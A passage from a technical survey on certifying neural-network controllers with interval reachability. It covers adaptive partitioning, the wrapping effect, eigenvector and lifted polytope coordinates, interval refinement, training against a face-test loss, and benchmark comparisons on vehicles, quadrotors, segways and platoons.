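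The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of states. Halving every side of a box once gives 16 pieces for the leader vehicle and 256 for the leader and follower together. Harapanahalli and colleagues therefore cut only where and when the boxes expand. Their algorithm handles one control interval at a time:

1. Follow each box for a fraction of the interval, such as a tenth, and measure how much its width has changed.
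2. Extrapolate this change to the end of the interval.
3. If the predicted width exceeds a chosen limit, go back to the start of the interval, halve every side of the box, and repeat the procedure on each piece.
4. Otherwise, follow the box to the end of the interval.

The method is called contraction-guided because the measured change shows whether nearby trajectories are drawing together or spreading apart. One maximum depth limits the number of cuts, and another limits how many pieces get their own network bound. The smallest pieces can reuse the affine bound of a larger piece that contains them, which saves time because calls to the verifier usually take up most of the computing time. In the growth formula, every cut reduces E(0), but only a new network bound reduces g.

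The vehicle experiment separates these two effects. The vehicle is a bicycle model with four states, and its controller has two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs and updates its command every 0.25 seconds. The starting box is 0.2 wide in each position coordinate, and the program follows it for 1.25 seconds of the vehicle's motion. With a maximum depth of 2 for cuts and 1 for network bounds, the program computed a final box with a volume of 1.689 in 1.58 seconds. Raising the depth for network bounds to 2 reduced the volume to 0.787 but increased the computing time to 3.33 seconds. Cutting the starting set in advance gave a volume of 1.988 in 1.85 seconds at the first pair of depths, and 0.803 in 4.27 seconds at the second.

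They also compared five methods on a double integrator, a discrete-time system with a position and a velocity, controlled by a small ReLU network. The starting box has sides of 0.5, and the table gives the area of the computed set after five steps.

| Method | Coarse setting: time, area | Fine setting: time, area |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction-guided cuts | 0.079 s, 0.10 | 0.833 s, 0.0075 |
| ReachMM, uniform cuts | 0.259 s, 0.15 | 1.466 s, 0.0090 |
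| ReachLP, uniform cuts | 0.212 s, 0.15 | 3.149 s, 0.010 |
| ReachLP, cuts guided by simulation | 0.913 s, 0.53 | 2.164 s, 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | 0.956 s, 0.54 | 3.681 s, 0.012 |

With uniform cuts in ReachMM, the finer setting reduces the area by a factor of about 17 and takes less than six times as long. Choosing the cuts adaptively reduces the area further, though by less, and nearly halves the time. The example has only two states, and the tools' settings do not correspond, so the ranking may not carry over to larger systems.

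### One step at a time or several at once

Wrapping occurs whenever a program replaces the reachable set with a new box. Instead of using smaller boxes, a program can reduce wrapping by drawing new boxes less often. In the rotation example, computing a 90° turn in one step is exact, but computing it as two 45° turns doubles the box's width.

Akinwande and colleagues distinguish *concrete* from *symbolic* propagation in discrete-time systems. A concrete analysis computes a box after one step and uses it as the starting set for the next. A symbolic analysis links the equations for several steps through their intermediate states and computes a box only at the end. A state in the final box must then come from a sequence in which each step starts where the previous one ended, up to the error in the bounds on the plant and the network.

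The computation grows with each step because each step adds another copy of the plant and the network to the problem. Akinwande and colleagues solve these problems with mixed-integer programs. For a network with 200 hidden ReLUs, such as the leader vehicle's, ten steps would involve up to 2,000 on-off switches, compared with 200 for one step. They therefore split the steps into blocks. In a car benchmark with 50 steps, they cover the first 47 with four blocks of ten steps and one of seven.

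The combined method handles the last three steps backwards, by computing a set of states that are certain to reach the goal. If the forward set lies inside this set, the proof is complete. The return check works the same way, with the starting set as the goal. On the car benchmark, the combined method took 261 to 385 seconds, depending on network size, while forward analysis alone took 1,158 to 2,928 seconds. But on a six-state aircraft model, proving that the system reaches its goal took up to three hours with the combined method and about two hours or less with forward analysis alone.

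Affine bounds can treat several steps together with less computation. The program treats the repeated closed loop as one deep network and bounds it in a single pass. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) does this for the whole horizon. This avoids intermediate boxes, but errors from the ReLUs can build up through the copies of the network, as they do in any deep network. Nath and colleagues keep the problem manageable by training a tracking controller with at most 100 neurons. A large planning model supplies the path, and the proof covers only the small controller and the vehicle as they follow that fixed path.

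When each box is computed only from the one before, the return check certifies that the union of all the boxes up to time T is invariant, because the return argument applies to every state in them. When a symbolic analysis covers several steps at once, the boxes still contain the invariant set S, but their union may not be invariant. This makes no difference for trajectories that start in X.

### Measured looseness in current tools

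A ranking of methods at one time horizon says little about another, as the bicycle-model experiment of Jafarpour and colleagues showed.

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) measured how the bounds from NNV 2.0 loosen as the time horizon grows. NNV 2.0 encloses the reachable set in a new box at every step. They compared it with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which solves an equation on a grid over the state space and never has to fit a shape around the set. They tested both methods on a rover with three states, steered by a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 units. The rover's position estimate can be wrong by 0.5 metres in each direction and its heading estimate by 0.1 radians. Both methods computed the set of states from which the rover might hit an obstacle within a given time, so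 a larger volume for this set means that fewer states are provably safe.

| Time horizon | Hamilton-Jacobi volume | NNV 2.0 volume | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the growing ratio to the wrapping effect, but another of their runs suggests that the new boxes explain only part of it. When they let NNV carry each piece of the set forward without drawing a box around the whole set, the ratio at one second fell from 2.38 to 2.04. However, the number of pieces grew exponentially, which made this approach impractical beyond one second. The two methods also bound the network with different verifiers, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

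The grid method was also faster, taking about 27 seconds on a graphics processor compared with 15 minutes on 24 processor cores. But its grid already has a million points for only three states.

Interval boxes can also grow so large that they give no bound at all. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, Shen and Chou (2026) tested *immrax* on the equations of a quadrotor with 12 states, using 128 random starting boxes and a horizon of ten steps. In up to 95% of cases, the numbers overflowed and the computed set had infinite volume. The results were still very loose when they cut each starting box into 64 pieces. Their own tool, DiffReach, took slightly longer but gave much tighter sets because it records how each state depends on the starting state.

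The quadrotor's equations probably contribute to these failures because they contain the tangent of the pitch angle, which has no finite bound once the pitch interval includes 90°. A box that widens through wrapping can reach 90° even if the real aircraft stays nearly level. The resulting infinite set is still a valid over-approximation, but it can't be used to determine whether the quadrotor is safe.

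DiffReach's sets also loosen over long runs. Shen and Chou compared the volume of its sets for a neural-network-controlled quadrotor with the volume covered by simulated trajectories. Among runs that stayed finite, the median ratio was 1.9 at the original horizon and 18.6 at five times that length. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces along the roll, pitch and yaw angles reduced the ratio at the longer horizon to 6.2 and the share of runs that became infinite from 42% to 24%.

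Cutting helped less on a ten-joint robot arm with 40 states. Simulated positions of the arm's tip spanned 0.48 horizontally, while the computed interval was 0.84 wide without cuts and 0.74 wide with 512 pieces. Halving a side doubles the number of pieces, so 512 (2⁹) pieces are only enough to halve nine of the 40 sides once.

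## Changing the shape of the set or retraining the controller

Splitting a face cannot rescue a box that trajectories really leave. The mechanical system from the discussion of failed checks, with position x₁, velocity x₂ and a commanded acceleration u, has no invariant box around the origin at all:

x₁' = x₂, x₂' = u.

Tighter bounds or a better controller won't change this, so the candidate set needs a different shape. In other cases the shape is suitable but the controller isn't. It may then be easier to train a new controller together with its proof than to keep refining the bounds on the old one.

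### Coordinates along the eigenvectors

Harapanahalli and Coogan give this system the controller u = −2x₁ − 3x₂. The closed loop then has two eigenvectors, which are directions along which the state moves straight towards the origin, and the corresponding eigenvalues are −1 and −2. The coordinates

y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂, y₂ = −x₁ − x₂

measure the state along these two directions. For the first, y₁' = 2x₂ + u = −2x₁ − x₂ = −y₁. Similarly, y₂' = −2y₂. Neither coordinate affects the other, so every box around the origin in these coordinates is invariant.

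The box where y₁ and y₂ lie between −1/2 and 1/2 is a parallelogram in the original coordinates, with corners (0, 0.5), (1, −1.5), (0, −0.5) and (−1, 1.5). It leans so that a state far to the right always has a velocity to the left. The inward speed is 1/2 on the faces where y₁ = ±1/2 and 1 on the faces where y₂ = ±1/2. A disturbance added to the acceleration changes each of these speeds by its own size, so the set stays invariant for disturbances of up to 1/2.

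The change of coordinates makes it more important to bound the plant and the controller together. On the face y₁ = 1/2, the plant's term is 2x₂ = −2y₁ − 4y₂, which lies in [−3, 1]. The command is u = y₁ + 4y₂, which lies in [−1.5, 2.5]. Adding the two ranges gives an upper bound of 3.5 on the rate, although the true rate is −1/2 everywhere on the face. The interaction-based approach cancels the y₂ terms and gives the exact rate.

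A *parallelotope* is the n-dimensional version of a parallelogram. Harapanahalli and colleagues prove that a parallelotope is invariant if the corresponding box passes the face test in the new coordinates. The network needs only an extra linear first layer that converts the new coordinates back into the old ones. They bound the plant's derivatives in the original coordinates and transform the result, because rewriting a nonlinear plant in new coordinates often produces complicated formulas with very loose interval bounds.

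### When the eigenvalues are complex

A closed loop that oscillates as it comes to rest has complex eigenvalues −a ± ib, where a is the rate of decay and b the speed of rotation. Its eigenvectors are complex too, so they don't provide real coordinates that separate the motion. Other coordinates may still work. An undisturbed linear system in the plane with these eigenvalues has an invariant parallelogram exactly when b ≤ a.

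We can assume that the parallelogram is centred at the origin, since averaging an invariant convex set with its mirror image gives another invariant set. Choose coordinates in which it is a square of half-width 1, and let the closed-loop matrix in these coordinates be [p q; r s]. The square is invariant if and only if

p + |q| ≤ 0 and s + |r| ≤ 0.

It follows that −qr ≤ |q||r| ≤ ps. The determinant of the matrix is ps − qr = a² + b², so a² + b² ≤ 2ps. Since p and s add up to −2a, their product is at most a², so b² ≤ a². Conversely, if b ≤ a, the matrix [−a b; −b −a] satisfies both conditions.

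For the mechanical system with u = −kx₁ − dx₂, the condition becomes d² ≥ 2k. If k = 2, the damping gain d must be at least 2. With d = 1, the vehicle still comes to rest, but no parallelogram is invariant in any coordinates.

Polygons with more sides can remain invariant under faster rotation. Consider the rotation x₁' = −ax₁ + bx₂, x₂' = −bx₁ − ax₂ and a regular polygon with 2m sides, each at distance 1 from the origin. On the face x₁ = 1, x₂ reaches tan(90°/m), so the highest outward speed is −a + b tan(90°/m). A regular hexagon is therefore invariant up to b = 1.73a and a regular octagon up to b = 2.41a. The rotation with damping 0.5, for which the return check failed, has b = 2a. A regular octagon is invariant for it with a margin of 0.086, but a square or regular hexagon is not invariant.

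### The leader and the follower

The eight-state system of Harapanahalli and colleagues has only real eigenvalues, so eigenvector coordinates suit it. Only the leader is controlled by a neural network, the one described at the start. In each direction, the follower accelerates by 6 times its distance from the leader plus 7 times the difference in velocity. It has the same acceleration limit and disturbance range as the leader.

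The procedure starts from the resting state and has four steps.

1. Bound the leader's network by two linear functions with the same slope, over a small region around the resting state.
2. Combine this slope with the plant's derivatives to obtain a linear approximation of the closed loop.
3. Compute its eigenvectors and use them as coordinates.
4. Choose a box in these coordinates and run the face test.

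The eigenvalues are −6, −6, −4.26, −4.12, −1, −1, −0.95 and −0.93. The box has half-widths of 0.05 in four coordinates, 0.08 in two and 0.11 in the other two. It passed the test, and the whole check took 0.38 seconds.

Running the embedding system forward from this box for 90 time steps, and backward until the test failed, then produced the 93 nested sets in 40.28 seconds. If each step added one set, only two of the 93 are larger than the original box, so the first guess was close to the largest set the backward run found.

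All of these sets are small. The first keeps the leader within 0.06 of its resting position in each direction, while the nearest obstacle is about 3.4 from the origin. The certificate covers the vehicles only once they have nearly come to rest. A safety proof for the journey must separately show that the vehicles pass the obstacles and reach the set without a collision.

### Adding faces with an extra variable

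A parallelotope in n dimensions has 2n faces. To handle polytopes with more faces, Harapanahalli and Coogan add variables to the system, a technique called *lifting*. In the mechanical example they add one variable:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂, y₃ = x₁ + x₂.

The cube in which x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂ all lie between −1 and 1 corresponds to a hexagon in the original plane, with corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). The extra limit on x₁ + x₂ cuts off the two corners of the square where the position is at its limit and the velocity points outward.

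The hexagon is invariant under u = −2x₁ − 3x₂. On the face x₁ = −1, the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1 implies x₂ ≥ 0, so x₁ cannot decrease. On the face x₂ = −1, x₁ lies between 0 and 1, so x₂' = 3 − 2x₁ is at least 1. On the face x₁ + x₂ = −1, the sum increases at a rate of 2. The same argument applies to the three opposite faces by symmetry.

To run the face test, a program has to express the motion in the three new variables. There are many ways to do this, because the same state can be written with different combinations of them. The standard choice, the pseudoinverse, is

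x₁ = (2y₁ − y₂ + y₃)/3, x₂ = (−y₁ + 2y₂ + y₃)/3,

and the lifted system becomes

y₁' = (−y₁ + 2y₂ + y₃)/3,
y₂' = (−y₁ − 4y₂ − 5y₃)/3,
y₃' = (−2y₁ − 2y₂ − 4y₃)/3.

On the lower face y₁ = −1 of the cube, y₂ and y₃ range over [−1, 1], and the smallest value of y₁' is (1 − 2 − 1)/3 = −2/3. The test fails because it includes points such as (−1, −1, −1), which correspond to no real state because y₃ differs from y₁ + y₂.

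*Interval refinement* uses the relation y₃ = y₁ + y₂ to shrink each face before bounding the motion. On the face y₁ = −1, y₂ = y₃ + 1 lies in [0, 2], and intersecting this with the original limits leaves [0, 1]. Then y₃ = y₂ − 1 lies in [−1, 0]. The smallest value of y₁' is now (1 + 0 − 1)/3 = 0, so the face passes.

The same calculation on the other lower faces gives the following speeds, where a face passes if the value is at least zero.

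| Lower face | True smallest speed | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = −1 | 0 | −2/3 | 0 |
| x₂ = −1 | 1 | −2/3 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ = −1 | 2 | 0 | 4/3 |

Without refinement, interval bounds fail to certify an invariant set on two of its three lower faces. With refinement, they certify the set, and only the third face still has a bounding error, which is 2/3.

That last error comes from the way the program expresses the state. If it uses x₁ = y₃ − y₂ and x₂ = y₂ instead, the lifted system is y₁' = y₂, y₂' = −y₂ − 2y₃ and y₃' = −2y₃. With refinement, all three computed speeds are exact. Every choice describes the same motion for actual states. The choices differ only at points where the relation doesn't hold, and the bounds differ because intervals include some of those points. Harapanahalli and Coogan treated the choice as an adjustable parameter and found in their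 experiments that adjusting it was crucial.

The test only requires the refined intervals to contain all the real states on a face. Each interval is an intersection of ranges that contain every value the real states can take, so refinement never removes a real state. If all the refined faces pass, Nagumo's theorem applies to the polytope as before, even if the cube is not invariant for the lifted system.

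### How much refinement is worth paying for

With several extra variables there are many relations, and combining them can tighten the intervals further. Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling*, compare two ways of combining them. The exact way solves two linear programs per variable to find its smallest and largest possible values. With two original and six extra variables, each evaluation of the embedding system requires 16 linear programs for each of the 16 faces, or 256 in total.

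The method that needs less computation uses only interval arithmetic on a selection of relations. It starts with one relation for each extra variable, which expresses that variable in terms of the original ones. It then adds combinations of two relations at a time, in ten different proportions. Each relation gives a range for every variable in it, and the program intersects the ranges for each variable. Gould and colleagues prove that with this selection, adding a variable never loosens the refined limits of the existing ones.

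The test system for both methods is the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system with two states and no controller. The starting box has sides of 0.2, and the program follows it for 2π time units. The extra variables are combinations of the two states at evenly spaced angles, so each adds a pair of parallel sides to the enclosing polygon.

| Extra variables | Linear programs: final size | Time | Interval arithmetic: final size | Time |
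|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.41 | 5.78 s | 29.41 | 0.026 s |
| 4 | 3.991 | 14.38 s | 4.780 | 0.021 s |
| 6 | 1.322 | 23.55 s | 1.659 | 0.027 s |

Going from two to six extra variables shrinks the exact bound by a factor of 22 but quadruples the time. With six, the faster method gives a bound about 25% larger in roughly a thousandth of the time. It is usually the better choice, because adding four variables barely increases its running time here. The experiment measures the size of a reachable set, where extra sides reduce the wrapping effect. It does not test invariance, so the same improvement may not occur in a face test.

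The computing time for refinement becomes noticeable in larger systems. Gould and colleagues also bounded the motion of a line of vehicles passing an obstacle, with two extra variables per vehicle that each add a position to a velocity. Plain interval bounds overlapped the obstacle, but the refined bounds did not, which proved that all the vehicles avoid it. For three vehicles, refinement took 0.03 seconds, compared with 3.1 seconds for CORA, a toolbox that uses zonotopes. For twelve vehicles, with 48 states and 24 extra variables, refinement took 35 seconds and CORA took 13.

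Knowledge of the system can suggest good extra variables. In one model of an enzyme reaction, the extra variables are combinations of concentrations that the reaction leaves unchanged. Their rates of change are exactly zero, so their limits never widen, and the relations between the variables help tighten the limits on the individual concentrations.

### Training with the face test in the loss

All the methods so far take the controller as given. Harapanahalli and Coogan instead choose a polytope first and train the network until the polytope passes. Their training loss is

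data loss + λ Σ relu(computed outward speed + ε),

where the sum runs over all the faces. The data loss measures how far the network's commands are from those of a controller it should imitate. The number λ sets the weight of the face test, and ε is a small safety allowance. A face contributes nothing once it moves inward at a computed speed of at least ε.

Each training step works as follows.

1. Refine the faces and compute the outward speed on each, using the current network.
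2. Calculate how the loss changes with each weight of the network and with the parameter that selects the lifted system.
3. Adjust the weights and the parameter to reduce the loss.
4. Stop if every face passes.

Step 2 works because software can compute gradients through interval bounds and CROWN, which consist of arithmetic and a few functions such as maxima. When training stops, the last evaluation of the face test is already the proof, but if training never stops, the method gives no certificate.

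### The segway

A segway is a vehicle that falls over unless its controller keeps balancing it. The model has three states (tilt angle, speed and tilt rate) and eleven physical parameters, each of which may be off by 2%. The network has two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs and imitates a standard linear controller. Harapanahalli and Coogan use the eigenvectors of the linear closed loop to set the directions of the set's faces. To tighten the bounds, they split each parameter's range in half and take the worst speed over all 2,048 combinations.

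Compiling the program took 139 seconds, and training then took 595 steps and 11.4 seconds. The certified set has a volume of 0.00152. FI-ODE, the comparison method, certified a volume of 0.158, about a hundred times as large, but took 2,758 seconds instead of 150.

They suspect that the volumes differ because FI-ODE shapes its set during training, while their polytope stays fixed. *FI-ODE* (Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) supports this. Its set is an ellipsoid, xᵀPx ≤ c, and every training step updates the matrix P along with the network's weights. The training examples move with the ellipsoid's boundary.

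The comparison is still weak evidence of how large a polytope the method could certify, because Harapanahalli and Coogan fixed the directions and limits of the faces, and therefore the volume, before training. A larger polytope might have passed too. The two methods also differ in how finely they check the boundary. Huang and colleagues cover the surface of the ellipsoid with small boxes centred on grid points and run CROWN on each, so their bounding errors are small. The polytope test uses one evaluation for each face and combination of parameter ranges, and its errors grow with the size of the set.

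One advantage of ellipsoids is that every stable linear system has an invariant one, even when its eigenvalues are complex. But the direction in which the system must move to stay inside changes from point to point on the surface, so a single interval evaluation can cover only a small part of it. The number of small boxes needed to cover the whole surface grows exponentially with the number of states.

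### Platoons with up to 56 states

Harapanahalli and Coogan tested how their method scales using platoons of vehicles moving along a line. Each vehicle has a position and a velocity, and a disturbance can change its acceleration by up to 10%. All the vehicles share one network with three hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. Every third vehicle is a leader that measures its own state and its distance from other leaders, while the rest measure only their position and velocity relative to their neighbours.

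The candidate set gives each vehicle a hexagon like the one above. In the smallest hexagon, position and velocity each lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and their sum lies between −0.08 and 0.08. When the position is 0.1, the velocity must therefore be at most −0.02, so that face has a positive margin. The corresponding face of the first hexagon had a margin of zero.

| Vehicles | States | Variables after lifting | Setup | Training | Steps |
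|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 36 s | 6.9 s | 724 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 64 s | 58 s | 725 |
| 16 | 32 | 48 | 128 s | 170 s | 807 |
| 22 | 44 | 66 | 264 s | 408 s | 890 |
| 28 | 56 | 84 | 478 s | 1,040 s | 1,267 |

With seven times as many states, a training step takes about 86 times as long. This growth is steep, but much slower than the growth in the number of grid cells. Splitting each axis of a 56-dimensional box into just two would divide each face into 2⁵⁵ pieces, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶.

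This training used no data loss, so the network only had to pass the test and was not rewarded for smooth driving, fast convergence or low energy use. The system's structure also helps, because each vehicle interacts with only a few others and one small network controls them all. A robot with the same number of states may be much harder to certify if its joints all affect one another.

### What the training selects for

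The computed outward speed on a face is e − m, the bounding error minus the margin. Training can reduce this speed by increasing the margin, which makes the closed loop more robust, or by reducing the error, which only makes the loop easier to analyse. The computed speed can fall even if training shrinks the margin, as long as the error shrinks by more.

The system with the cancelling network illustrates this. Let

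x₁' = −x₁ + 2x₂ + kx₂, x₂' = −x₂,

and suppose training can adjust only the network's gain k. The candidate set is the square of half-width 1. On the face x₁ = 1, the true worst outward speed is −1 + |2 + k|, which is lowest at k = −2. A program that bounds the plant and the network separately computes 1 + |k|.

| Gain k | Margin | Computed speed, bounded separately | Computed speed, bounded together |
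|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

With separate bounds, training moves the gain from −2 towards 0. The loss falls throughout, even though the controller starts out making the square invariant and ends up doing nothing. With joint bounds, training moves the gain to −2 and the square passes the test. A falling loss is therefore not evidence of a better controller unless the test eventually passes. A tight bound matters more in training than in checking a finished network, because a loose bound can move training away from controllers that work.

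A ReLU whose input changes sign on a face also widens the gap between the affine bounds, so training can reduce the loss by moving the ReLU's kink off the face or by giving the unit less weight. Either change makes the controller closer to linear on that face. This does little harm near an equilibrium, where a linear controller often works well. It could do more harm on a large set, or where the controller needs to react abruptly to avoid an obstacle.

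The shape of the set also affects training. If the set is a parallelogram, training for the mechanical system can succeed only with enough damping that the linear gains satisfy d² ≥ 2k. A more lightly damped controller might respond just as well, but it would need a set with more sides.

### Letting the set change during training

Letting the set change reduces the influence of its initial shape. Harapanahalli and Coogan plan to do this next for polytopes, and other recent methods already do something similar. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function and uses simulated trajectories to expand the training region during training. Many earlier methods fixed this region in advance, which could exclude states from which the controller would have succeeded. A second stage refines the result, and α,β-CROWN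 verifies it.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli and colleagues train a quadrotor's controller on a region that they enlarge in a hundred stages. They start with 1% of the final dimensions, move to 2% once the bounds prove that neighbouring trajectories converge, and continue in the same way. The final region covers ten states, including positions within 10 of the origin, velocities within 5, and roll and pitch angles within 22.5°. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The first stage is easier because the bounds are tight on a small region, and each later stage starts with a network that nearly passes.

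This certificate does not prove that the region is invariant. Some simulated trajectories left it, although the controller brought them back. If a Lyapunov function has been verified to decrease throughout a region, one can obtain an invariant set by taking the states where the function is below a threshold, chosen low enough that the whole set lies inside the region. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) does this in discrete time, where the proof must also account for every state the system can reach in one step from the region, because a trajectory can jump across a boundary without touching it.

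### Is a controller that is easier to certify also better?

Retraining the controller can be expected to help somewhat, because a larger margin allows a larger disturbance and training against worst-case bounds penalizes failures at states that random examples rarely include. On the segway, Huang and colleagues tested each controller from 1,000 starting states, with both the states and the physical parameters chosen to make it fail. Their full method kept every trajectory inside the set and was the only one with a robust certificate. Ordinary training kept 50.4% inside, and a robust linear controller kept 92.8%.

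But this test measures the property the method was designed to achieve. The results also show that a controller can do well in tests under parameters that its certificate doesn't cover. With adversarial training but without boundary sampling, 97.8% of the trajectories stayed inside the set under the worst parameters found, yet the certificate held only for the nominal parameters.

Shen and Chou's comparison is more independent because it measures success at a task. They train dynamics models and controllers with a penalty on the size of the computed reachable sets, for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped object. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty made the reachable sets much tighter but slightly worsened prediction or tracking. They then compared a planner that used the certified models and their reachable sets with an ordinary planner that used ordinary models. The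 two performed about equally well with little or no disturbance, but under large disturbances the planner that used reachable sets succeeded more often, especially with the quadrotor. Part of this gain may come from the planner rather than the training, because the planner took the reachable sets into account when choosing a path. The guarantees cover a finite time and do not include an invariant set.

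Harapanahalli and colleagues suggest that training may also make the controller more robust than the proof can show, because it has to overcome the bounding error as well as the real dynamics. They offer this to explain why the quadrotor recovered outside its certified region. In the face test, if the error stays at e, a face can pass only if its margin is at least e. The explanation is plausible, but the simulations don't establish it. Training may instead have reduced the error, and a controller can behave well outside a certified region just because the region was conservative.

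An engineer can tell these cases apart by estimating the margin separately. Suppose two controllers both have a computed outward speed of −0.1 on their worst face. One might have a margin of 0.1 and no bounding error, and the other a margin of 1 and an error of 0.9. The second can withstand ten times the additional disturbance, but the training loss is the same for both. Splitting the faces or solving a mixed-integer program would reveal the difference. The comparison should also include measures of task performance, such as travel time and energy use, because a controller can achieve a large margin by braking harder than it needs to.
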